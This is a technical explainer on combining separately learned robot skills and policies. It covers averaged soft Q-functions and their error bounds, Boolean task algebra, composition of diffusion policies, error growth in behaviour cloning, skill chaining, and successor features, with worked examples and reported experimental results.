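C sums disagreement over future steps, and L sums C over future steps, so the bound can grow with the square of the planning horizon. Suppose the robot chooses between the same two actions forever, with immediate rewards of 4.6 and 0 for one skill and 0 and 4.6 for the other. With γ = 0.9, the average is too high by 14.5 and the bound on the loss is 131. With γ = 0.99, these figures are 160 and about 15,800.

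The actual loss is zero. Both actions are overestimated by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change, and the combined policy is the best one. Its total value at γ = 0.9 is about 30, far less than the loss the theorem allows. Haarnoja and colleagues call the bound "likely quite loose".

### Pushing cylinders and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, where an arm had to push a cylinder to a point on a table. They trained some policies to push the cylinder to the correct left-right position only and one to push it to the bottom edge, then combined them to reach three points along that edge. They also trained policies directly on each point. They repeated the experiment with two other algorithms, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and normalized advantage functions (NAF), which restricts the Q-function to a quadratic shape. Each cell below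 gives the average final distance from the target, first for direct training and then for the combination.

| Target | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.12 | 0.34, 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.43 |

With soft Q-learning, the combined policy was about as accurate as one trained from scratch and needed no new data from the simulator. The differences in accuracy were small compared with the variation in the results. DDPG's policies also combined well, even though the divergence between two different deterministic policies is infinite, so a large divergence evidently does not mean that a combination will fail.

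On the real arm, the stacking policy took less than two hours to train and succeeded in all 20 test runs without an obstacle. Haarnoja and colleagues then added an obstacle and ran each policy ten times. The avoidance policy brought the block close to its target but never stacked it. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the block in three runs. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the block in all ten.

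Ten successes are encouraging but do not rule out a substantial failure rate. A policy that failed a quarter of the time would still succeed ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests. The two skills were also easier to combine than their names suggest, because the avoidance policy was also rewarded for moving towards the target block. Both policies were therefore trained to move the arm in roughly the same direction. The trial used one fixed obstacle, so it does not show what would happen if the skills conflicted more sharply.

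### When the best policy for the average collides

Combining two skills this way can go wrong for two reasons. First, the averaged Q-function may lead to a worse policy than the best one for the averaged reward. The lemma and theorem are about this *approximation loss*. Second, even the best policy for the averaged reward may break a rule that one of the skills was meant to enforce, and a bound on approximation loss does not limit this *constraint loss*.

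Suppose an arm has one decision left and can either push through the obstacle or take a safe action. The stacking Q-function assigns 12 to pushing through, because that gets the block into place, while the avoidance Q-function assigns it −10. Both assign 0 to the safe action.

| Action | Stacking | Avoidance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collide | 12 | −10 | 1 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged Q-function is higher for the action that causes a collision. With λ = 1, the avoidance policy alone would collide about once in 22,000 runs, but the combined policy collides in 73% of runs. Since this is the last decision, the averaged Q-function is exact and the approximation loss is zero, so the collisions result from the averaged reward itself.

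A larger penalty reduces collisions, but as with the water penalty on the six-tile floor, the right size depends on the other reward. If the avoidance skill assigns the collision a value of −14, the average becomes −1 and the arm still collides in 27% of runs. Reducing the rate to one in a million would require a value of about −40. Adding a third skill that assigns both actions the same value weakens the penalty. With avoidance at −14, the average becomes (12 − 14 + 0)/3, or about −0.67, and the collision rate rises from 27% to 34%.

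Urain and colleagues avoid the problem by giving forbidden actions a value of minus infinity. When a robot is close to an obstacle and moving towards it, their obstacle component assigns this value to every acceleration that does not brake hard enough. Adding any finite value to minus infinity still gives minus infinity, so the constraint holds for the current action whatever the scale of the other rewards. But the method chooses only the next acceleration, not a whole route, so the robot may still reach a state where every action is forbidden.

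### Correcting the average

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call the averaging method "compositional optimism" and show where the optimism does harm. In one of their simulated tasks, a green square gives a reward of 1 for the first skill and 0 for the second. A nearby red square does the reverse, and a yellow square in another direction gives 0.75 for both. Leaving aside discounting and entropy, the move towards green and red has a value of 1 under each skill, because each skill has a square worth 1 in that direction. The average for that move is therefore 1, compared with 0.75 for the move towards yellow. But the robot can't be on both squares at once, so the move really earns an average of 0.5. Because the overestimate affects only this move, the averaged values wrongly rank it above the move towards yellow.

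Hunt and colleagues replace the bound C with an exact correction. For an equal mix of two skills it satisfies

C(s,a) = −λγ Σ T(s′|s,a) log Σ √(π₁(a′|s′) π₂(a′|s′)) exp(−C(s′,a′)/λ)

The earlier bound assumed that the robot would always take the action with the largest future correction next. This formula gives each later action its own correction. Subtracting C from the averaged Q-function gives exactly Q*, so the approximation loss disappears. In the example, the correction lowers the value of moving towards green and red from 1 to 0.5, so the robot goes to yellow.

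The robot has to learn the correction, but it can reuse the data from training the original skills. It needs a separate correction for each pair of skills, and learning becomes much harder with three or more skills. A neural network only approximates the correction. The approximation still worked well in versions of the three-square task with a five-jointed arm, a jumping ball and an ant-like robot, while plain averaging did badly.

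Hunt and colleagues also tested a more cautious method, generalised policy improvement. It works out how well each existing policy would do on the new reward and favours the action with the highest value. The resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well on that reward as every original policy. In a small gridworld, this method did well when the skills pulled in opposite directions and the robot had to choose one, while averaging favoured neither. Averaging did better when one skill rewarded going left and the other going up, because the robot could do both.

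None of these methods removes constraint loss. In the collision example, the exact correction is zero, but the arm still collides. Generalised policy improvement guarantees a good score on the averaged reward, and colliding scores better on that reward than avoiding the obstacle.

*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) extends the bounds to many other ways of combining rewards, and to ordinary reinforcement learning without entropy, for which Haarnoja and colleagues had said no guarantee was available. When rewards are averaged, the new bound adds up the gap between the average of the skills' best values and the best of their averaged values. In the example with values of 4.6 and 0, that gap is 4.6 − 2.3 = 2.3, even though the policies are deterministic.

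The bound still grows with the horizon. Adamczyk and colleagues show that the total error in the Q-function is at most the largest one-step error divided by 1 − γ. A gap of 2.3 in each later state gives a limit of about 21 at γ = 0.9 and about 228 at γ = 0.99. They suggest using such bounds to rule out impossible Q-values while a robot trains on the combined task. In their gridworld experiment, this made training faster.

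The same theory covers taking the smaller of two rewards instead of averaging them. In the collision example, the smaller value is −10 for colliding and 0 for the safe action, so the arm chooses the safe action. But the comparison applies to each step separately. Over a longer run, later rewards above 10 could still make an early collision worthwhile.

### Combining policies learned from demonstrations

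Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a short sequence of movements remains. At each stage, a neural network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability and points towards more probable movements. Multiplying two distributions adds their logarithms, so adding scores is the counterpart of adding soft Q-functions. This correspondence is exact for finished movements but only approximate for movements that still contain noise.

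Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, take a weighted average of the scores of two existing policies. They prove that for some weight, the combined score's mean error is no larger than the better policy's, because the two policies' errors can partly cancel. The theorem does not give the weight, so they try several and keep the one with the highest success rate. In a simulated cup-placing task, a policy using camera images succeeded 42% of the time, one using three-dimensional point clouds 62%, and the best mix 86%. On a real robot placing bottles, the two policies succeeded in 7 and 11 of 20 runs, and the mix in 13.

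Mixing policies can also lower the success rate. On a simulated hammering task, one policy succeeded 76% of the time and the other never did, and several mixes of the two succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of the smaller gains may also come from picking the best of many noisy success rates. The theorem assumes that both policies are imperfect estimates of the same ideal policy, so it does not cover mixing a policy for stacking with one for avoidance. A lower score error also does not guarantee that the robot will obey a constraint.

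Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Diffusion Policies*, study a case closer to combining different requirements. Their simulated racing drone must follow a particular track and fly through gates of a particular size. They train a single network to estimate the effect of each factor separately, then add the effects for combinations of track and gate size that were not in its training data. The drone passed 26 of 30 gates in these new combinations. When the researchers applied the same addition to 12 separately trained networks, the drone passed only 3. They caution that this comparison can't isolate the cause because it changes several things at once, including how much data each network is trained on.

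Adding the effects is exact only if the track gives no further information about the gate size once the drone's observation and action are known. Mitra and colleagues tested this by making the expert's speed depend on particular combinations of track and gate. As this interaction grew stronger, the number of gates passed fell from 26 to 11. A network that received both factors together was unaffected. They also derive a limit on how far the drone can stray from its intended path, but the limit is wider than the gates, so, like the 2018 theorem, it is too loose to guarantee success in practice.

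*Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also addresses obstacles that were absent during training. It adds an obstacle cost while a trained policy is producing its movements. Earlier methods corrected each planned position separately, which could push one point away from the obstacle without producing a workable detour. Here the policy plans each move relative to the previous position, so each position depends on all the moves leading to it. Suppose a plan has five moves, and the obstacle cost pushes the third and fourth positions sideways by one unit each. The first three moves each receive a push of two units, the fourth a push of one and the fifth none, so the arm begins its detour early.

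On a real arm, this method completed the task without a collision in 105 of 140 runs, compared with 8 of 140 for a method that corrected absolute positions one at a time. It still treats the obstacle as a weighted cost, which discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out. It also applies this cost only to a reference point on the end of the arm.

Costs of this kind have another weakness when there are two good ways around an obstacle. Partway through removing the noise, the policy's estimate of the final movement may be an average of the left and right routes, which can run straight through the obstacle. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani point out in *CS-Pi* (2026) that a correction calculated from that average may lead towards neither route.

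Their method checks each movement after the policy has produced all of it. If the movement is unsafe, the method finds the nearest safe one, adds some noise back and lets the policy finish it again. The further the movement had to shift, the more noise the method adds, which gives the policy a chance to switch from one side of the obstacle to the other. This repeats until the policy itself produces a movement that is safe to within a small tolerance. If that takes too many attempts, the robot can use the nearest safe movement instead, at the risk of failing the task.

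This method completed a simulated shelf task without a collision in 81% of runs, compared with 55% for choosing the nearest safe movement and 32% for guidance by a cost function. On a real arm, it succeeded in 55% of runs, compared with 40% for the nearest safe movement. A plan's safety depends on how accurately the robot estimates the obstacle's position, and the real arm used a camera for this estimate. The method can also include preferences, such as holding a full cup upright. It first adjusts a movement to suit the preference and then moves it into the safe set, so the safety constraint takes priority however strong the preference is.

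## Tasks made of goals that combine exactly

Averaged Q-functions can overestimate returns, but for one family of tasks, engineers can combine learned values without error. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that share an environment and differ only in where the robot should end up. A robot that has learned a few of these tasks can optimally perform any combination of them built from AND, OR and NOT, without further training.

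### A separate value for every goal

Suppose four corridors meet at a crossroads, and each ends in a goal. Goal g₁ is two moves to the west, g₂ six to the north, g₃ two to the east and g₄ four to the south. Each move gives a reward of −0.1. A run ends when the robot stops on a goal. The reward for stopping is 2 if reaching that goal completes the task and −0.1 if it does not. Task A is to reach g₂ or g₃, and task B is to reach g₁ or g₂, so "A AND B" means going to g₂.

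Ordinary Q-functions do not contain enough information to find g₂. In task A, moving east from the crossroads is worth 1.8, because g₃ is two moves away. Every other move is worth 1.6, because the best plan afterwards is to turn round and go to g₃. This is true even after moving north, since carrying on to g₂ would earn only 1.4. In task B, moving west is worth 1.8 and every other move 1.6. The smaller of the two tasks' values is therefore 1.6 in all four directions, which gives the robot no reason to go north. The average is worse, because it is higher for east and west, which lead to goals that count in only one task.

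Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace the ordinary Q-function with an extended one, Q(s,g,a), which stores a value for each goal g. This value is the total reward the robot earns if it takes action a in state s and then finishes at g by the best route. During training, finishing at any other goal brings a penalty too large for a shorter route to offset. At the crossroads, their formula multiplies the gap of 2.1 between the highest and lowest rewards by the ten moves between the two most distant tiles, giving a penalty of at least 21. The ordinary Q-value of an action in a given state is the largest of its extended values over all the goals.

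Extended Q-functions combine as follows:

Q for "A AND B" = min(Q_A, Q_B)

Q for "A OR B" = max(Q_A, Q_B)

Q for "NOT A" = (Q_all + Q_none) − Q_A

Q_all belongs to a task in which every goal is desirable, and Q_none to one in which no goal is. The table gives the value of each goal from the crossroads, assuming the best first move towards that goal.

| Task | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
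| A | −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| A AND B | −0.3 | 1.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| A OR B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| NOT A | 1.8 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| All goals wanted | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| No goal wanted | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The robot heads for the goal with the highest value in the row. For "A AND B" that is g₂, even though that goal is the farthest of the four.

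### Why the formulas are exact

The value of each goal splits into two parts:

Q(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r(g)

G is the total reward on the way to g, and r(g) is the reward for stopping there. All the tasks share the same G, so

min(G + r_A, G + r_B) = G + min(r_A, r_B)

The right-hand side is the value for a task whose final reward is the smaller of the two, which is how Nangue Tasse and colleagues define "A AND B". The same argument works for OR and NOT.

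The argument requires the tasks to have the same states, actions, dynamics and rewards before the goal, because otherwise G would differ between them. Goals must be absorbing, meaning that the run ends when the robot reaches one. Moves must always succeed, so that a robot heading for g is certain to finish there. The theorem also assumes no discounting. With discounting, a robot that has to finish on an unwanted goal may gain by delaying, so its best route could depend on whether that goal is wanted in the task.

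"Optimal" here means optimal for the combined reward. If g₂ were 24 moves away, it would be worth −0.4 under "A AND B", and the robot would stop at g₁ or g₃ instead, where it would get −0.3. The lava example had the same trade-off between a penalty and a long detour. Here the designer can prevent this trade-off by making the gap between wanted and unwanted rewards larger than the total reward lost on the longest route. The robot also needs a separate check for impossible requests, because given "A AND NOT A", which no goal satisfies, it drives to the nearest goal.

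The formulas remain exact if goals have graded rewards, but the results no longer follow Boolean logic. Suppose task A gives some goal a reward of 1.2, on a scale from −0.1 to 2. "NOT A" then gives it 0.7, and so does "A AND NOT A", which in Boolean logic would give every goal the minimum, −0.1. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) extends the theory to such tasks using lattices, a more general structure than Boolean logic.

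In the 2020 experiments, a robot in a four-room gridworld learned two tasks: reaching either top room and reaching either left room. These two tasks were enough to cover all 16 combinations of the four rooms. In a version with 40 goals, the method needed seven learned tasks, while an earlier method that could combine tasks only with OR needed 40. The researchers also trained an agent in a video game, from images alone, to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, without further training. However, an extended Q-function takes more data to learn than an ordinary one.

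### Two learned tasks are enough

The last two rows of the table contain every number in the rows above them. For example, row A takes its values for g₂ and g₃ from the row where all goals are wanted, and its values for g₁ and g₄ from the row where no goal is wanted. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this holds for any number of goals, provided that goals have only two possible rewards. With 16 goals, their method learns two extended Q-functions instead of the original method's six.

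To combine tasks, the program then finds the goals they share, {g₂, g₃} ∩ {g₁, g₂} = {g₂}, and looks up the stored values, without any arithmetic on Q-values. It can also detect immediately when the tasks share no goal. For every goal the robot can reach, the two stored values differ by exactly 2.1, so with perfect learning a single function would be enough.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the methods in gridworlds with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both methods reached the optimal policy, but the two-task method reached it sooner. In the video game, both ended with about the same score. The original method needed fewer training rounds for each Q-function but more in total, because it trained four neural networks instead of two. Learning the extra tasks did not improve the final policies.

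### When moves can fail

The same researchers then made the gridworld robot slip, so some of its moves went in the wrong direction. They retrained both methods at each slip rate, up to 50%. Both methods scored close to the best possible at low rates and fell short at high rates, with the original method falling further short. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that NOT is mainly responsible, because it combines the errors of three learned functions. At a 50% slip rate with 16 goals, the original method scored 0.51 lower than the two-task method on formulas with 20–40% of their terms negated, and 1.34 lower on formulas with 60–80% negated. In the video game, slipping affected the two methods about equally.

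They also prove that no small set of Q-functions can be enough in every random environment. In their counterexample, the robot acts only once, by choosing one of the possible sets of goals. The environment then sends it to a random goal in that set and subtracts 0.5/n² from its reward, where n is the number of goals in the set. Reaching a wanted goal gives a reward of 1, and reaching any other goal gives 0.

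Suppose there are three goals and the robot wants g₁ or g₂. The button for exactly those two earns 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The button for g₁ alone earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The button for all three earns about 0.61 on average, because it leads to g₃ a third of the time. An extended Q-function cannot identify the best button, because its value for g₁ includes a large penalty for finishing at g₂, and its value for g₂ includes a large penalty for finishing at g₁. The combined policy therefore presses a single-goal button and earns 0.5.

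For every set of wanted goals, the best button is the one for exactly that set. With 20 goals there are more than a million sets, each with its own best policy. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no method that takes maximums or weighted averages over a small number of Q-functions can always be optimal. They built this environment to be as difficult as possible, and results were much better with the slipping robot. In *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman bound the combined policy's performance in random environments instead of guaranteeing exact optimality.

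### Lava on the way to a goal

All the tasks must give the same rewards before the goal, so "avoid lava on the way" cannot be one of the tasks to combine. A designer can put the same lava penalty in every task, but cannot then turn it off for only some of them. "NOT lava" is a valid formula only if lava is one of the goals, and then it means that the run must not end there, though the robot may still drive across it.

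Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) write in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that the original algebra "cannot handle problems of avoidance". They give the example of a truck that must avoid certain neighbourhoods only when carrying hazardous materials.

One solution is to add a bit to the state that records whether the robot has touched lava. Reaching the charger with the bit off is then a different goal from reaching it with the bit on, and "charger AND NOT touched lava" specifies the first. This turns the rule about the route into a rule about the end state, so the algebra applies again.

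Leahy and colleagues instead add penalties for passing through certain regions, and calculate how large these must be. A step in an unwanted region carries C times the penalty of an ordinary step, and a step in a region that the task specifically forbids carries C² times the penalty. They set C to at least the number of steps in the longest detour the robot could need. If an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.1 and C is 100, the other two penalties are 10 and 1,000, so no detour is long enough to make entering a forbidden region worthwhile.

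If the robot only has to pass through as few unwanted regions as possible, combining tasks remains exact in an environment where moves always succeed. The robot will still enter an unwanted region if there is no other way to the goal. A stricter version puts avoiding the forbidden regions first, but its guarantee requires further assumptions, such as using only one trained "not" policy at a time. Without them, the robot may loop forever.

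### Tasks with several stages

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extends the algebra to tasks such as "go to a button, then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region". A reward machine tracks the current stage, and a planner works out which event would bring the task closer to completion and which events would make it fail. The robot then combines its trained skills to pursue "at a button AND NOT in a blue region AND NOT been in a blue region" in the first stage, and replaces the button with the cylinder in the second. The state includes a record of broken constraints, like the lava bit above.

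Each skill earns a reward of 1 for stopping where its condition holds and 0 for anything else. There is no penalty for moving, but rewards are discounted. Discounting does no harm here because a reward of 0 stays 0 however long it is delayed, so a permitted route is always worth more than a forbidden one, whatever its length. In the invented lava example, with a discount factor of 0.69, the eight-step detour would be worth about 0.05 and the route through the lava 0. The designer has no penalty to tune, but a neural network's errors could easily hide a difference that small.

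Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task and obeys its constraints if moves always succeed and the robot can bring about every event in the machine from any state. The policy may not be the fastest, since a robot fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another is closer to the office. If the nearest coffee machine is at the bottom of a one-way ramp, the second condition fails, and the robot may fetch the coffee and then be unable to deliver it. *Comp-LTL* (2024), which builds ordered tasks from Leahy and colleagues' method, first maps which moves between regions are feasible, then plans only sequences that the environment allows.

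In an office gridworld, an agent learned 11 skills in 100,000 training steps and then reused them for four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning did not learn this task in 400,000 steps, but a method that learned a separate policy for each stage did. The skill machine performed close to the optimum with no further training. In the video game, where the skills were imperfect, their errors built up over several stages and sometimes caused failures on the harder tasks. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof repeated the office tasks, two extended Q-functions again did as well as the full set.

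### What demonstrations would have to provide

In all of these exact results, designers chose the goals, the rewards for reaching them and the penalty for each move, and the robots learned by trial and error rather than from demonstrations. To build the same parts from demonstrations, a learner would need to find out which goals count as success in each task and how to reach every goal.

A reward from standard inverse reinforcement learning is not enough for the first of these, because its unknown shaping term and scale can change which of two rewards is smaller. If the learned reward for task A were 3 too high at every goal, "A AND B" would send the robot to g₁, which is not a desired goal in task A. A learner could avoid this by inferring only whether each goal is desired and then assigning the standard rewards.

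Even learning whether a goal is wanted requires demonstrations from the right starting points. From the crossroads, an expert at task A always goes to g₃ and an expert at task B always goes to g₁. A learner that assumed these were the only wanted goals would conclude that the tasks have no goal in common. To show that g₂ is also wanted in both tasks, the experts would have to start at least three tiles up the northern corridor, where g₂ is the nearest wanted goal.

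Routes are easier to obtain, because a recorded run shows how to reach every place it passes through. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) uses this by relabelling each run as if a state it visited had been its goal. The learner must also join parts of different runs. If one run goes from g₁ to g₃ and another from g₄ to g₂, the first half of the first run and the second half of the second make a route from g₁ to g₂. *OGBench* (2024), a set of tests for learning to reach goals from recorded data, calls this "goal stitching" and notes that it is needed even when every demonstration is optimal. Any error in the learned routes or their values would make the combination approximate.

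Demonstrations can also supply the reward that all the tasks share until the goal is reached. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) wrote each task's own reward by hand and learned a shared one for how to behave along the way, such as how fast to move a robot arm. When they learned the shared reward from a single task, the agent trained alongside it behaved correctly, but a new agent trained on the finished reward did not. With rewards learned from one type of task, new agents reached 82–93% of the target speed on that type but only 20–50% on others. Learning from many types of task at once produced a reward that transferred. Such a reward would meet the algebra's condition because it is the same for every task, but this also means an operator could not switch off one of its rules for a single task.

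## Separately learned policies that are switched while running

Many robots carry several finished policies and run them one at a time, unlike the block-stacking arm, which blended two skills' action probabilities at every step. For example, one policy might pick up a table leg and another might attach it. The result depends on how well each policy performs in the states where it takes over, which may differ from the states it was trained on.

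### How copying errors grow

Engineers often train such policies by behaviour cloning, where one mistake can lead to another. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded the resulting loss by a term that grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task lasts H steps and gives up to 1 point per step. In the states the demonstrator visits, the copied policy picks a wrong action with average probability ε. Over H steps it makes about εH mistakes, and with each one it can lose all the remaining points, at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most about εH × H = εH².

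For example, a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays on a narrow bridge, and its first mistake drops it into the river for the rest of the run. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it loses an average of 4.9 points on a 100-step bridge and 18.8 points on a 200-step one, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If the robot could climb straight back and lose only one point per fall, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 points.

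DAgger makes use of such recoveries by having an expert label the states that the learner's own policy reaches. Its bound replaces one factor of H with μ, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where the expert can recover in a step or two, μ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to H. On the bridge, μ can be as large as H, so the bound does not improve.

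### Why longer tasks need not be harder to copy

The square-law bound treats the error rate ε as fixed while the task gets longer. But longer tasks also produce longer demonstrations, which contain more to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used this to prove a better bound for ordinary behaviour cloning. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

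J(expert) − J(copy) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, R is the highest total reward possible in a run, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from. The task's length affects the bound only through R. If the task gives 1 point for success at the end, R is 1 and the bound is the same for short and long tasks. If it gives up to 1 point per step, R equals the number of steps, H, and the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

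The proof counts runs that contain a mistake, rather than individual mistakes. If a candidate policy would disagree with the expert at least once in 10% of runs, each demonstration has a 10% chance of revealing a disagreement, whether the run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The chance that the policy matches all of 50 demonstrations is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With 1,000 candidates and 100 demonstrations, there is a 97% chance that every candidate this bad is ruled out. The remaining candidates match the expert from start to finish in more than 90% of runs, so on average they lose less than 10% of R.

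The bound requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. It is independent of length only if the learner uses one rule for all steps, as almost all practical systems do. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, the set of candidates is far larger, log|Π| grows with H, and the square law applies again. DAgger can still help there. With a single shared rule, Foster and colleagues prove that no method improves on their bound in general, even if it can question the expert during training. They also show that experts who act randomly are harder to copy. The loss then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the task's length.

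In their experiments, a copied policy for a simulated walking robot lost about the same share of reward regardless of task length, and one for an Atari game did slightly better on longer tasks.

This theory is difficult to apply to robots with continuous actions. A copy that steers a tenth of a degree away from the expert at every step never matches the expert exactly, so the proportion of perfect runs is zero. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), this makes such analyses ill-suited to continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with task length. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 14 metres after 100 steps.

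Error can grow exponentially even when the robot's own dynamics are stable, because the feedback between the robot's movement and the imperfect policy magnifies it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* finds that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of states prevent this growth. It also gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies, such as diffusion policies, may avoid it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* studies two other remedies: committing to a short sequence of actions at a time, and adding exploration to the expert's data. The simulated walker also has continuous actions but showed no such growth, so exponential growth does not always occur.

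### Copying the last action

Some tasks, such as drying off before recharging, require memory. Giving the copied policy a record of its recent observations and actions provides that memory, but it can also make the policy worse. Demonstrators mostly continue what they are already doing, so the last action is an excellent predictor of the next one.

Suppose a demonstrator waits 50 steps for a door to open and then drives for 50 steps. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong on only one of those 100 steps, an error rate of 1%, but a robot that follows it waits forever and loses the whole reward.

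A policy that learns probabilities fails in a different way. After waiting for one step, the demonstrator waits again 49 times and drives once. A policy that looks only at its last action therefore has a 2% chance of setting off at each step, whether the door is open or closed. In 63% of runs, it sets off while the door is still closed.

A better policy would look at the door. With enough demonstrations, the learner should find that policy, because the two rules disagree at one step in every demonstration. But that is only one step in 100, and recognising an open door in a camera image is much harder than reading off the last action, so a learner with limited data may learn the rule based on the last action instead. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that copied policies are often unstable in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

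DAgger removes the advantage of repeating the last action. When the robot waits at an open door, the expert labels each step "drive", so the training data now contain many steps where repeating the last action is wrong. Another option is to leave out past actions and give the policy only the facts the task depends on, such as whether the robot is wet, but this requires knowing or inferring which facts those are.

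### Chaining skills

Suppose a robot runs ten skills in order, and each succeeds 95% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but only if each skill is still 95% reliable in the states where the previous skill leaves the robot. Engineers usually measure a skill's reliability from its own starting states. If one in ten successful runs of each skill ends in a state the next skill can't handle, the chain succeeds only 23% of the time.

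Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, express this condition with two sets. A skill's initiation set, I, contains the states from which it succeeds. Its termination set, β, contains the states in which its successful runs end. Each termination set must lie inside the next skill's initiation set:

βᵢ₋₁ ⊂ Iᵢ

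One way to make separately learned skills work in sequence is to retrain each skill on the states where the previous one ends. But a skill that starts from more varied states usually ends in more varied states too, so the range of starting states widens along the chain until some later skill can't handle them all. In furniture assembly, for example, an arm may attach one leg but knock the others across the table.

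Lee and colleagues therefore retrain both the current skill and the next one. They train a classifier to distinguish between states from which the next skill has succeeded and states in which the current skill ends. The current skill then receives a bonus reward for ending in a state that resembles those successful starting states. It learns to attach its part and leave the workspace tidy, while the next skill learns to handle the remaining variation in where it starts.

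They tested this on a simulated seven-jointed arm that assembled a table and a chair. Each took four skills, one for each part the arm had to attach. Each skill learned from hand-written rewards and 200 program-generated demonstrations. During this first stage, the parts' starting positions and orientations varied by only about 2 centimetres and 3 degrees.

A policy trained by behaviour cloning alone moved the arm near the furniture but rarely picked anything up. A single policy trained on the whole task, with both rewards and demonstrations, attached less than one part on average. Four skills retrained only to accept a wider range of starting states completed the table in 59% of runs but never completed the chair. They learned the chair's first three steps, but by the fourth the starting states were too varied. Adding the bonus for good endings raised the success rates to 87% for the table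 and 56% for the chair.

Even the 56% figure corresponds to about 87% reliability for each of the four skills, so long chains need very reliable skills. The set-up also made each handover easier than it might be elsewhere, because the arm returned to a resting position after each part and the simulator reported when a skill had succeeded. Lee and colleagues left real robots to future work. Because the four skills were retrained together for one order, the experiment doesn't show that they would work in a different order without further training.

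### Choosing from a library of policies

A chain runs its skills in a fixed order, but a robot can also choose among stored policies at every step to suit a task it has never seen. To do this, it needs an estimate of how well each policy would perform on that task.

Successor features provide this information when the reward is a weighted sum of features, φ(s,a)·w. For each stored policy π, the robot learns

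ψ^π(s,a) = E[φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + …]

where the run begins with action a in state s and follows π from then on. These are the discounted feature totals from Abbeel and Ng's argument, calculated separately for every state and first action. The policy's Q-value on a task with weights w is simply ψ^π(s,a)·w. A new task changes only w, so the robot can evaluate its whole library without further training.

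The robot then applies generalised policy improvement, as in Hunt and colleagues' experiments, and takes the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy. Suppose one policy collects red parcels and another collects blue ones. One room holds three red parcels, another holds two blue ones, and the new task gives 1 point for a parcel of either colour. Ignoring discounting, the red policy would earn 3 points from the start and the blue policy would earn 2, so the robot collects the red parcels first. After that, the red policy would earn nothing more and the blue policy would still earn 2, so the robot switches to the blue policy and collects the remaining two parcels.

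Zhao and Li (2026) prove the method's guarantee that the recombined policy is never worse than any stored one in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*. They credit the theorem to Barreto and colleagues.

The proof starts with a robot that picks the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy and then follows that policy for the rest of the run. This is at least as good as following any one stored policy from the start, because that policy's own action was among the options. At the next state, the robot can choose again, and by the same argument this is at least as good as keeping the same policy. Each further choice delays the point at which the robot commits to one policy. Because of discounting, rewards after that point matter less the later it comes, so in the limit the comparison also holds for a robot that chooses again at every state.

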